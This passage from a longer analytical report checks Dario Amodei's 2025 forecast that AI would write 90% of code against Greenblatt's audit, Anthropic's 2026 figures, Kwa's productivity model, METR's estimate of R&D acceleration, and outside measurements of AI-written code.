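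The press mostly reported the first answer. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) opened by reporting that AI generated about 90% of the code used within the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put a similar claim in its headline. Redwood Research did not blame the journalists, since Amodei had made the stronger statement first and never clearly withdrew it.

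Amodei was more consistent about jobs. He repeated his comparative advantage argument from March, telling Benioff that if Claude wrote 90% of the code, a company would usually need "just as many software engineers", and possibly more, because each could get more done.

He also put the gain at roughly tenfold, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The formula above gives a factor of ten only for people who do nothing but write code. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites results published with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, in which Anthropic's own employees had reported that Claude was speeding them up by only 20% to 40%. That is about what the formula would give for engineers who spend 30% of their time coding.

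### Greenblatt's audit

The most careful check came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a little over seven months after the forecast. He tested it against Anthropic's own code, the reading most favourable to Amodei apart from the one that lets him choose the companies. He reached three conclusions:

- AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged.
- AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines on some teams, but these were a minority.
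- If one counts every piece of useful code, including scripts that somebody ran only once, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Greenblatt relied on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check his 50% figure. One employee had claimed at a conference that the true figure was 90%, a claim Greenblatt came to regard as "straightforwardly false". He also had a small stake in the outcome, because he had predicted that Amodei's forecast would fail.

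Figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 support him. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. Linear growth between those two points would put the share at roughly 45% in October 2025. Growth may not have been linear, but to reach 90% in September 2025, the share would have had to rise very quickly and then fall into the eighties by the following May.

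The third conclusion is the most helpful to Amodei, but it would take a great deal of one-off code to bring the total all the way to 90%. Suppose AI wrote half of the merged code and 95% of the one-off code:

| One-off lines for every merged line | AI's share of all lines |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3.5 | 85% |
| 8 | 90% |

Anthropic's researchers run many experiments, so a ratio of two or three is easy to believe. A ratio of eight is harder to believe, but about four would be enough if AI wrote 99% of the one-off code. Greenblatt did not think most people would interpret the forecast this way anyway. People who say how much code an engineer has written usually mean code that went into the product.

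Other people questioned whether lines were the right unit. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant's verdict was "False in the relevant sense", because a simple script can produce any number of lines. Another replied that lines were a bad measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code. Amodei later told Patel that he had been predicting the share of "the lines of code", so lines are the right test of the forecast, even if they are a poor guide to how useful AI is.

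Greenblatt agreed that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity. He guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so engineers produce more of it, and AI's share of the code rises much faster than their useful output.

### How many bits the miss cost

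Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. Amodei had given a range of dates without a probability, so Greenblatt assumed he saw a 50% chance of the prediction coming true within 4.5 months, the midpoint of the range. That implied about a 65% chance of it coming true within six months.

As of October 2025, Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast. That would be at least twice, and possibly more than three times, the 4.5-month midpoint of the forecast's range.

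He reckoned that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. Bits are a way of comparing two forecasters by looking at how much probability each gave to what actually happened:

lead in bits = log₂ (winner's probability ÷ loser's probability)

If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and it rains, the first wins by one bit because her probability was twice as high. She would win by two bits if the second had said 20%, and by three if he had said 10%.

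Amodei's prediction missed. A 65% chance of success leaves a 35% chance of a miss. Greenblatt hadn't put a number on his own forecast, but if he had given a miss an 80% chance, he would have won by log₂ (80 ÷ 35), or about 1.2 bits. He was considering a full range of possible dates, so his calculation was probably somewhat different.

One bit is weak evidence. Someone who had thought Amodei's and Greenblatt's views of AI progress equally likely to be right should now favour Greenblatt's by two to one, and a single forecast that favoured Amodei's view by the same margin would cancel this out.

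But the score depends heavily on Amodei's confidence, which Greenblatt guessed was 65%. The next table varies that figure and keeps Greenblatt's assumed 80% chance of a miss.

| Amodei's chance of reaching 90% in six months | His chance of a miss | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.7 |
| 65% | 35% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.0 |

Greenblatt's choice seems generous to Amodei, since "I think we'll be there in three to six months" doesn't sound like something he would say if he thought there was a one-in-three chance of missing the window. If Amodei was 90% sure, his forecast scored three bits worse than Greenblatt's, and someone who initially found both views equally likely should now favour Greenblatt's by eight to one. This assumes that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. Greenblatt thought it would be reasonable to apply the forecast to all professional software engineering,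 and that it then looked "substantially worse".

### The case for Amodei

Amodei gave a number and a date, which few of the other executives did. Huang gave neither, Garman qualified his 24 months with "or some amount of time", and Altman said only that agents might join the workforce. Amodei's prediction was specific enough to be shown wrong. Greenblatt worried that his own criticism would discourage such forecasts, and he praised Amodei for making one.

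Journalists also misquoted Amodei, particularly on the second claim. Futurism's *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said That in Six* reported that 90% in six months was his worst case and that AI could be writing essentially all code in three months, when he had said twelve. Kahn erred in his favor, giving the window for the 90% as six to nine months, which would have given Amodei until December 2025. None of these mistakes affects whether AI was writing 90% of the code by 10 September.

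His strongest defence is that he was right about the direction and, at Anthropic, late by months rather than years. Shortly before he spoke, AI was writing a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. By October it was writing about half. Anyone who had expected the share to rise by a few points a year was much further off than he was. This defence applies only to Anthropic, because the share at most other businesses was still far below 90% at the start of 2026.

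In his interview with Patel, Amodei added that people had made too much of the 90%, which he called "a very weak criterion". Patel had pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, already write all of the final software in a sense, and nobody concludes that they do the programmer's job. Amodei agreed, and set out a series of milestones that he thought people had confused:

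1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's tasks, while engineers move on to managing it and to other higher-level work.
5. Companies need 90% fewer engineers.

He expected all five to happen eventually, but his March 2025 forecast covered only the first two. The list is a good answer to anyone who thought he had predicted mass redundancies, but it doesn't excuse the missed deadline, because the milestone he missed was the easiest of the five.

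### The missing admission

Greenblatt objected less to the aggressive forecast than to how Amodei talked about it afterwards. Amodei could have said in September that Anthropic was at about half and that he now expected 90% the following year. Instead he gave a range that included 90%, said a month later that the forecast was "absolutely true", and qualified this only when Benioff questioned him. Greenblatt acknowledged that anyone who listened to the whole exchange could get roughly the right idea. He suspected that in September Amodei had only a vague sense of the number and described it in a way that made progress sound faster.

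Greenblatt cared about this because of a much larger forecast. In the same month as Amodei's talk, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research. The code forecast was one of the few earlier chances to check whether the company's expectations were on track. Greenblatt feared that if Anthropic would not admit a small miss, it would be slow to admit a large one, even though its plans for reducing the dangers of AI depend partly on the public trusting what it says about them.

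He asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and explain how it had counted, which Anthropic did in June 2026. Four months earlier, Amodei had told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the lines and that "it happened at Anthropic". He also dated his forecast to "eight or nine months ago" when it was eleven months old, which made the deadline look two or three months later than it was. Anthropic's published share covers only merged lines. Amodei may have been using the broader measure, which also counts scripts and experiments, but he didn't tell Patel which one he meant.

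## Anthropic's figures for 2026 and the forecast of essentially all code

Amodei's second forecast was that AI may be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, a period that ended on 10 March 2026. Because he said only "may", a miss would not prove him wrong. The forecast had clearly not come true for code in general, since even Google reported only 75% six weeks later, but Anthropic was much closer.

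### Engineers who stopped writing code

In May 2026 an Anthropic employee told colleagues that "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself". Anthropic published the remark in *When AI builds itself* and labelled it an individual view. The employee had therefore stopped writing code in about December 2025, three months before Amodei's deadline.

For that employee, the forecast had come true early. But the employee also described a year of "leaning hard into Claudifying", and Anthropic chose which remarks to print, so the case is unlikely to be typical. In a survey of 132 engineers that Anthropic published in December 2025, staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, because engineers can have Claude write all their code and still spend the day directing it and checking the results.

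Even a complete count of the engineers who had stopped writing code would not give the share of the company's code written by AI, because some engineers merge more code than others. Suppose half of a company's engineers leave all the writing to AI and merge 10,000 lines each a month, while the other half merge 2,000 lines each and write half of them by hand. AI's share averages 75% across the engineers, but AI wrote 11,000 of every 12,000 lines, or 92% of the company's code. If every engineer merged the same amount, both figures would be 75%.

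Other claims that winter covered the whole company. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported in January that Claude generated more than 90% of the software behind its own new versions, and said this fulfilled Amodei's first forecast. It described that forecast as being about "production code", a phrase he had not used. The distinction matters because Anthropic later measured a lower share for merged code.

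### More than 80%, or 90% or more

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged as of May 2026. It explained in a footnote that its leaders' earlier figure of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, and that the measured figure was conservative.

Simple arithmetic can test whether the first part of the explanation is plausible. If AI wrote 80% of merged code and 95% of one-off code, its share of all code would reach 90% with two one-off lines for every merged line. In October 2025, when Greenblatt's audit put AI's share of merged code at about half, reaching 90% would have taken eight one-off lines for every merged line, assuming the same 95% share of one-off code. The leaders' figure had therefore become much easier to believe.

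The measured figure understates Claude's share because tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the total includes auto-generated files. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, 81 are traced to Claude, 4 are Claude's but were missed by the tracing, 5 are auto-generated, and 10 were written by people. The measured figure would be 81%, but Claude would have written 85 of the 95 lines that were not auto-generated, or 89%. These numbers are only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish the size of either correction.

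Indirect evidence suggests that the corrections are large. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging eight times as many lines as in 2024. If nearly 20% of those lines weren't Claude's, that share could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People seem unlikely to write more code by hand with Claude than they did without it, so much of that share is probably auto-generated code or code Claude wrote that wasn't traced to it.

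The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for other dates:

AI share = 1 − (handwritten lines per engineer ÷ merged lines per engineer)

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives the growth in merged lines per person for three quarters, compared with 2021–2024. The other columns show what the AI share would have been if people still wrote as much code by hand as before, half as much, or a tenth as much. These estimates assume that all the earlier code was handwritten, and they ignore auto-generated files.

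| Quarter | Merged lines per person | As much by hand | Half as much | A tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5× | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8× | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| April–June 2026 | 8× | 88% | 94% | 99% |

Greenblatt's estimate that AI wrote about half of the code in October 2025 fits the assumption that people had barely cut back on writing code by hand. By March, AI's share of the code was probably between 80% and the low nineties. For it to reach "essentially all", Anthropic's staff would have had to nearly stop writing code, as the employee quoted above had.

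In June, Anthropic still described that moment as being in the future, writing that humans "will stop writing code entirely" once AI's code is as good as theirs. By its own account that point was near, since many of its staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about equal. The second forecast, that AI would write essentially all code, had therefore not come true by its deadline, even at Anthropic, although it was true of some of its engineers.

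News coverage continued to use both percentages. In June, The Decoder gave Anthropic's share as over 90% in a headline and as more than 80% of production code in the article itself. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. The next day, LeMagIT's article about the filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), put the share at 90% in its headline.

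If that 90% refers to merged lines, the share rose by up to ten percentage points in five months. If it includes scripts and experiments, it matches the figure Anthropic's leaders had been giving since at least the winter. "Claude's code" could also mean one product family's code rather than the whole company's. On any of these readings, people or other tools still wrote about one line in ten.

### Eight times as many lines

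The number of lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

The figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very prolific people could raise it a lot. Some of the extra code also went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The work was useful, but as with Amazon's developer-years, the estimate doesn't mean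 that Anthropic saved four years of anyone's time.

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew, and the company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Staff gave a lower estimate of the gain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most optional extras. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was "somewhat lower".

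There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A controlled comparison would be better, but developers have become so unwilling to work without AI that METR (2026) could no longer get a reliable estimate from its own trial.

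### Kwa's model

In July 2026 Kwa estimated how much faster Anthropic's research must be going if its staff merge eight times as much code. He published the result on METR's site as his own opinion, noting that some colleagues disagreed and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa had.

His simplest version, a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

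research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He assumed that AI doesn't speed up the other work and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. An eightfold rise in code then gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.83, which means each doubling of code raises research output by 41%.

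The speed-up depends heavily on β. It would be 1.9 if researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the most that Amazon's developers reported, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

Kwa's result is higher than the earlier formula for comparative advantage allows. That formula assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so a researcher who spent half her time coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time. Kwa pointed out that, under this assumption, the researcher couldn't produce more than twice as much code either, because each project would still need the other work. Since Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, extra code must be able to replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might run five experiments instead of spending a day deciding which one to run.

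Kwa then tried different values for how easily code can replace other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. For each value, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
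| 1 (the simple version) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code output requires an enormous speed-up and leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same rise. The effects offset almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight, but much less closely when it rises by a factor of 2 or 50.

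A third version allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code. For example, if low-stakes work took up half of coding time before AI, coding would now be 22.6 times as fast for low-stakes code but only 2.8 times as fast for the rest. In this version, Kwa's plausible range falls to 2.33–2.66.

All of these results depend on the eightfold rise being real, but AI code may be wordier. Ten developers in a METR sample wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a research speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubted that wordiness could explain much more than this, because most of Anthropic's code was already AI-written when output was 2.5 times the old level and the newer models didn't seem much wordier, so the later rise to eight times must be mostly extra code.

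However, more code is useful only if somebody needs it. Kwa's colleagues at METR had used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the connections between a project's tasks. If half the code in the remaining 4.4-fold increase were worthless, useful code would have grown 2.2-fold and research output only about 1.5-fold in the simple version.

This objection challenges a central assumption of Kwa's model, that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. Given that assumption, he infers from the amount of code they produce that the code must be valuable. The inference fails if they produce it because they enjoy directing agents or because their managers like to see it. Anthropic also sells software, and code for a product may be well worth writing without advancing research.

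Kwa acknowledged these problems and settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. The estimate could also be too low, since AI probably helps with more than code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple version of the calculation would give 3.2.

In the quarter when staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, merged lines of code were 5.8 times the old level. Under the model, that implies research sped up 2.4 times from code alone. To reach four, AI would also have had to make all their other work 2.8 times as fast. That seems unlikely, which supports Anthropic's view that the staff's estimate was too high.

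### METR's estimate of twice the pace

Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so a company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done improves its models less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa used a rough formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed. Under this formula, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make overall progress 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

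Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress as an early warning of danger. In April 2026 it said it was well short of this. In a public risk report in August, it said the speed-up was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

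METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

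The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers:

- METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- On an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
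- When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also cautioned that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to more complex work.

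Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR did have the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

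In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.77 from Kwa's model. The match is partly luck, because both numbers have wide ranges and their baselines differ. Kwa compared 2026 with the years before coding agents, whereas METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. Still, both estimates suggest that an eightfold rise in lines of code goes with roughly a twofold rise in the speed of progress.

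### The forecast of January 2026

In January 2026 Amodei made a harder claim, that models might be doing most of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months. That range runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so the forecast was not yet due in early December 2026. Like the forecast of essentially all code, it was hedged, and "most" could mean anything over half.

The claim covers the rest of an engineer's job as well as writing code. Anthropic's records show rapid progress on some of that other work. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and staff had chosen which tasks to hand over.

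People still make most of the larger decisions. In a separate study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If an engineer's work were half planning and half execution, Claude would make 55% of the decisions, a narrow majority. The sessions date from October to April, so Claude's share may have grown since. They also exclude work that engineers do outside the tool, such as meeting customers or agreeing on priorities.

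Claude was also less reliable at deciding what to do next than at carrying out tasks. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

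The January forecast therefore already looks roughly true of the coding tasks that Anthropic's engineers give to Claude. It is much less likely to come true by January 2027 for an engineer's whole job, because people would also have to hand over most of the planning and review.

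## What outside measurements show about code and output

The figures Anthropic and Google publish about themselves are a poor guide to how much code AI writes at a bank or a hospital, and nobody keeps a record of all the code written worldwide. Some researchers have trained software to recognise AI-written code, others have counted the marks that coding agents leave on their work, and others have surveyed developers. Their results differ widely, partly because they cover different dates and partly because each method misses some things and overcounts others.

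### Recognising AI's code

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much open-source Python code came from AI.

1. They gathered about 4,000 functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that people had written, many of them in 2018, before AI could write usable code.
2. They had one language model describe each function in English, and another write a new function from the description. This gave them a human and an AI version of the same job.
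3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two apart. When they compared a random AI function with a random human one, neither of which had been in the training data, the AI function got the higher "AI" score about 96% of the time.
4. They ran the classifier on about 31 million functions from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code.

A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of functions it flags is not the share that AI wrote. The researchers corrected for this:

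AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones as AI-written. If it flags 30% of all functions, the actual AI share is (30 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 29%. If it flags only 10%, the AI share is about 6%, so correcting for the classifier's errors matters most when AI writes little of the code.

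The final version of *Who is using AI to code?* (Science, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. The abstract describes this as the current share, but the figure is for the end of 2024, according to *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, an article from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study. The article's title omits that the figure is for Python in the US. The 2025 version of the paper put the share at 30% in the US, 24% in Germany, 22% in India and 12% in China.

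The US estimate is close to the "more than 25%" that Google announced in October 2024. The methods differ, but the similarity suggests that Google was not yet far ahead of American programmers in general.

The estimate could be too low because the classifier was trained on code written by three OpenAI models, so it may miss code written by other companies' models or AI code that a person has reworked. It could also be too high if people's own coding style has grown more like AI's since 2018. The estimate covers only public code, and most companies keep their code private.

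### Counting agents' signatures

Researchers can also count the signatures that agents add to commits. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos reported in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (5 February 2026) that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. They expected that share to reach 20% or more by the end of the year.

Later counts mostly use pull requests, which are proposed changes, often made up of several commits, that developers submit for review before the merge. GitHub found that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub has an interest in a high number because it belongs to Microsoft and sells its own agent, but it also has data that outsiders can't see.

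Outsiders have found lower shares. The November edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found marks left by a coding agent on 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. A month later, Amplifying found them on 17.8% of 1,990. This is weak evidence of a fall, because each sample came from only two short windows. A fuller count of all October's public pull requests in 32 programming languages gave 30%.

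Claude Code's mark was on 16.9% of the pull requests in the December sample. This figure is not directly comparable to the 20% forecast for the end of the year, because the forecast was about commits, and agents differ greatly in how many commits they make per pull request.

Signatures mostly undercount AI's work. OpenAI's Codex leaves no public mark when a developer runs it on her own computer, and most code written in the AI editor Cursor appears under the developer's name. Claude Code's mark can disappear when a team combines several commits into one at the merge. A count can also break. Amplifying's weekly figure for Jules, one of Google's agents, fell from 23,134 pull requests to 9 between the two editions, more likely because the detection method stopped working than because almost everyone stopped using Jules.

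GitHub calls its 40% figure a minimum, and its totals suggest that it does miss some agents' work. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent draft were 40% of September's total, GitHub detected no agent draft in another 165 million, up from about 90 million in March. Even if the 110 million were 45% of the total, the rest would have grown by about half in six months. People probably did not start opening that many more pull requests by hand, so some of the increase must have come from undetected agents or ordinary automated tools.

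Like a marked commit, a signed pull request may contain a lot of human work. But agents tend to make larger changes. About 87% of the pull requests they started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. AI's share of lines could therefore be higher than its share of pull requests.

Other studies count projects instead of changes. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed some trace of a coding agent in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which covers 128,018 projects, puts the share at 22–29% by February 2026. These figures exclude autocomplete, which usually leaves no trace, and they count a project in full even if an agent was used on it only once.

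Developers use coding agents far more in new projects than in older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of agents in 72% of about 12,800 projects started after August 2025, compared with 26% of older projects. Among the projects that used agents, AI-labeled commits typically made up close to 30% of all commits in new projects and 10% in older ones.

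More than a quarter of the new projects with traces of an agent in their files had no commits labelled as an agent's work. Some of those developers may have set up an agent and never used it, but Robbes and colleagues suspected that much of the agents' activity left no label. Their sample also isn't typical of all software, since it includes only projects that at least ten people had bookmarked, and many of the new ones were tools for building or running AI agents.

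### Asking developers

Surveys can cover private code and autocomplete, which signatures miss. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, 979 of whom answered a question about AI's share of their code. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, EconoTimes reported. They expected 55% in 2026.

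The 42% is probably too high as an estimate of AI's share of all code that year. The survey covered only developers who had used AI at work, and the 42% includes AI-assisted code.

Managers give even higher figures. The software company New Relic commissioned a survey of 200 American technology decision-makers, published in June 2026. Two thirds said AI generated or significantly reworked between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. The respondents worked at larger companies that already used AI for software, and managers may know less about who wrote a piece of code than the people who submitted it.

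The largest survey separates code that AI wrote from code it only helped with. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers around the world estimated, between May and July 2026, how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. The averages were:

- 47% fully generated by agents
- 38% written by the developer with some AI assistance
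- 27% written by the developer without AI

The three shares add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Scaling them down to total 100% gives about 42% of the code written by agents and about 24% written by people with no help from AI.

An earlier JetBrains post about the same survey reported that 90% of developers used agents every week and 68% every day. Developers can use an agent daily and still write a lot of code themselves. Only about 22% said that agents generated more than 80% of their code. The proportion was 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea but around 16% in Europe.

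JetBrains' 47% is an average across developers, not lines of code, so it would understate agents' share of all code if the heaviest users of agents also produce the most code. Of the three groups into which JetBrains sorted developers, the one that relied most on agents made up 31% of developers and had agents write 84% of its code. If each of its members produced three times as much code as other developers, agents would have written about 61% of all the code. Even if this group had produced all the code, agents' share would be only 84%.

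These are still guesses. A developer who spends the day directing agents has little reason to count lines, and two people who work the same way may disagree about whether a heavily corrected draft is "fully generated" or "assisted". JetBrains discarded wildly inconsistent answers, such as those adding up to far more than 100%, and weighted the sample so that its own customers didn't dominate it.

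### The industry at Amodei's two deadlines

None of these measurements comes near Amodei's forecasts if he meant code in general. The table lists the measurements and his two deadlines in date order.

| Date | Forecast or measurement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Python functions by AI in the US (*Who is using AI to code?*) | 29% |
| 2025 | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, according to AI users (Sonar, in EconoTimes) | 42% |
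| 10 September 2025 | Amodei's first deadline | 90% |
| October 2025 | Projects with any trace of an agent (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*) | 15–19% |
| February 2026 | Projects with any trace of an agent (*Agentic Much?*) | 22–29% |
| 10 March 2026 | Amodei's second deadline | "Essentially all" |
| March 2026 | Pull requests drafted by an agent (GitHub, in Rojas) | 17% |
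| May–July 2026 | Code fully generated by agents, according to developers (JetBrains) | 47% |
| September 2026 | Pull requests drafted by an agent (GitHub, in Rojas) | More than 40% |

The best evidence for September 2025 is the 29% from nine months earlier and Sonar's 42% for the year. The 29% is probably too low, because AI's share was growing, and the 42% is probably too high. A reasonable guess is that AI was writing 25–40% of code worldwide, less than half of what Amodei had predicted. He could have been right only if Sonar's respondents underestimated AI's share of their own code by more than half.

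The second forecast was wrong by a similar margin. In March 2026, GitHub detected an agent's first draft in about one pull request in six. Even if GitHub missed two out of three such drafts, agents would have drafted only half of all pull requests, far from essentially all. Two to four months after the deadline, developers still reported writing about a quarter of their code without any AI.

### METR's first trial

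AI's share of code matters to most companies only if AI helps them produce more or better software. The most reliable way to test this is to randomize when developers may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Amodei made his forecast during the trial.

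The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long they would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available.

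The developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't look better just by producing more lines or commits. The researchers compared the time developers recorded for the same sort of work.

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

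The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them extremely well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, found evidence that five contributed, and warned that AI might well help in other settings or with later models.

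The developers' mistaken impression may be the more lasting result, because so much of the evidence about AI and programming is self-reported. Their error about time doesn't prove that survey respondents are wrong about shares of code, but it is a good reason to be careful with figures such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in 2026.

### The trial that developers avoided

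METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 codebases and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

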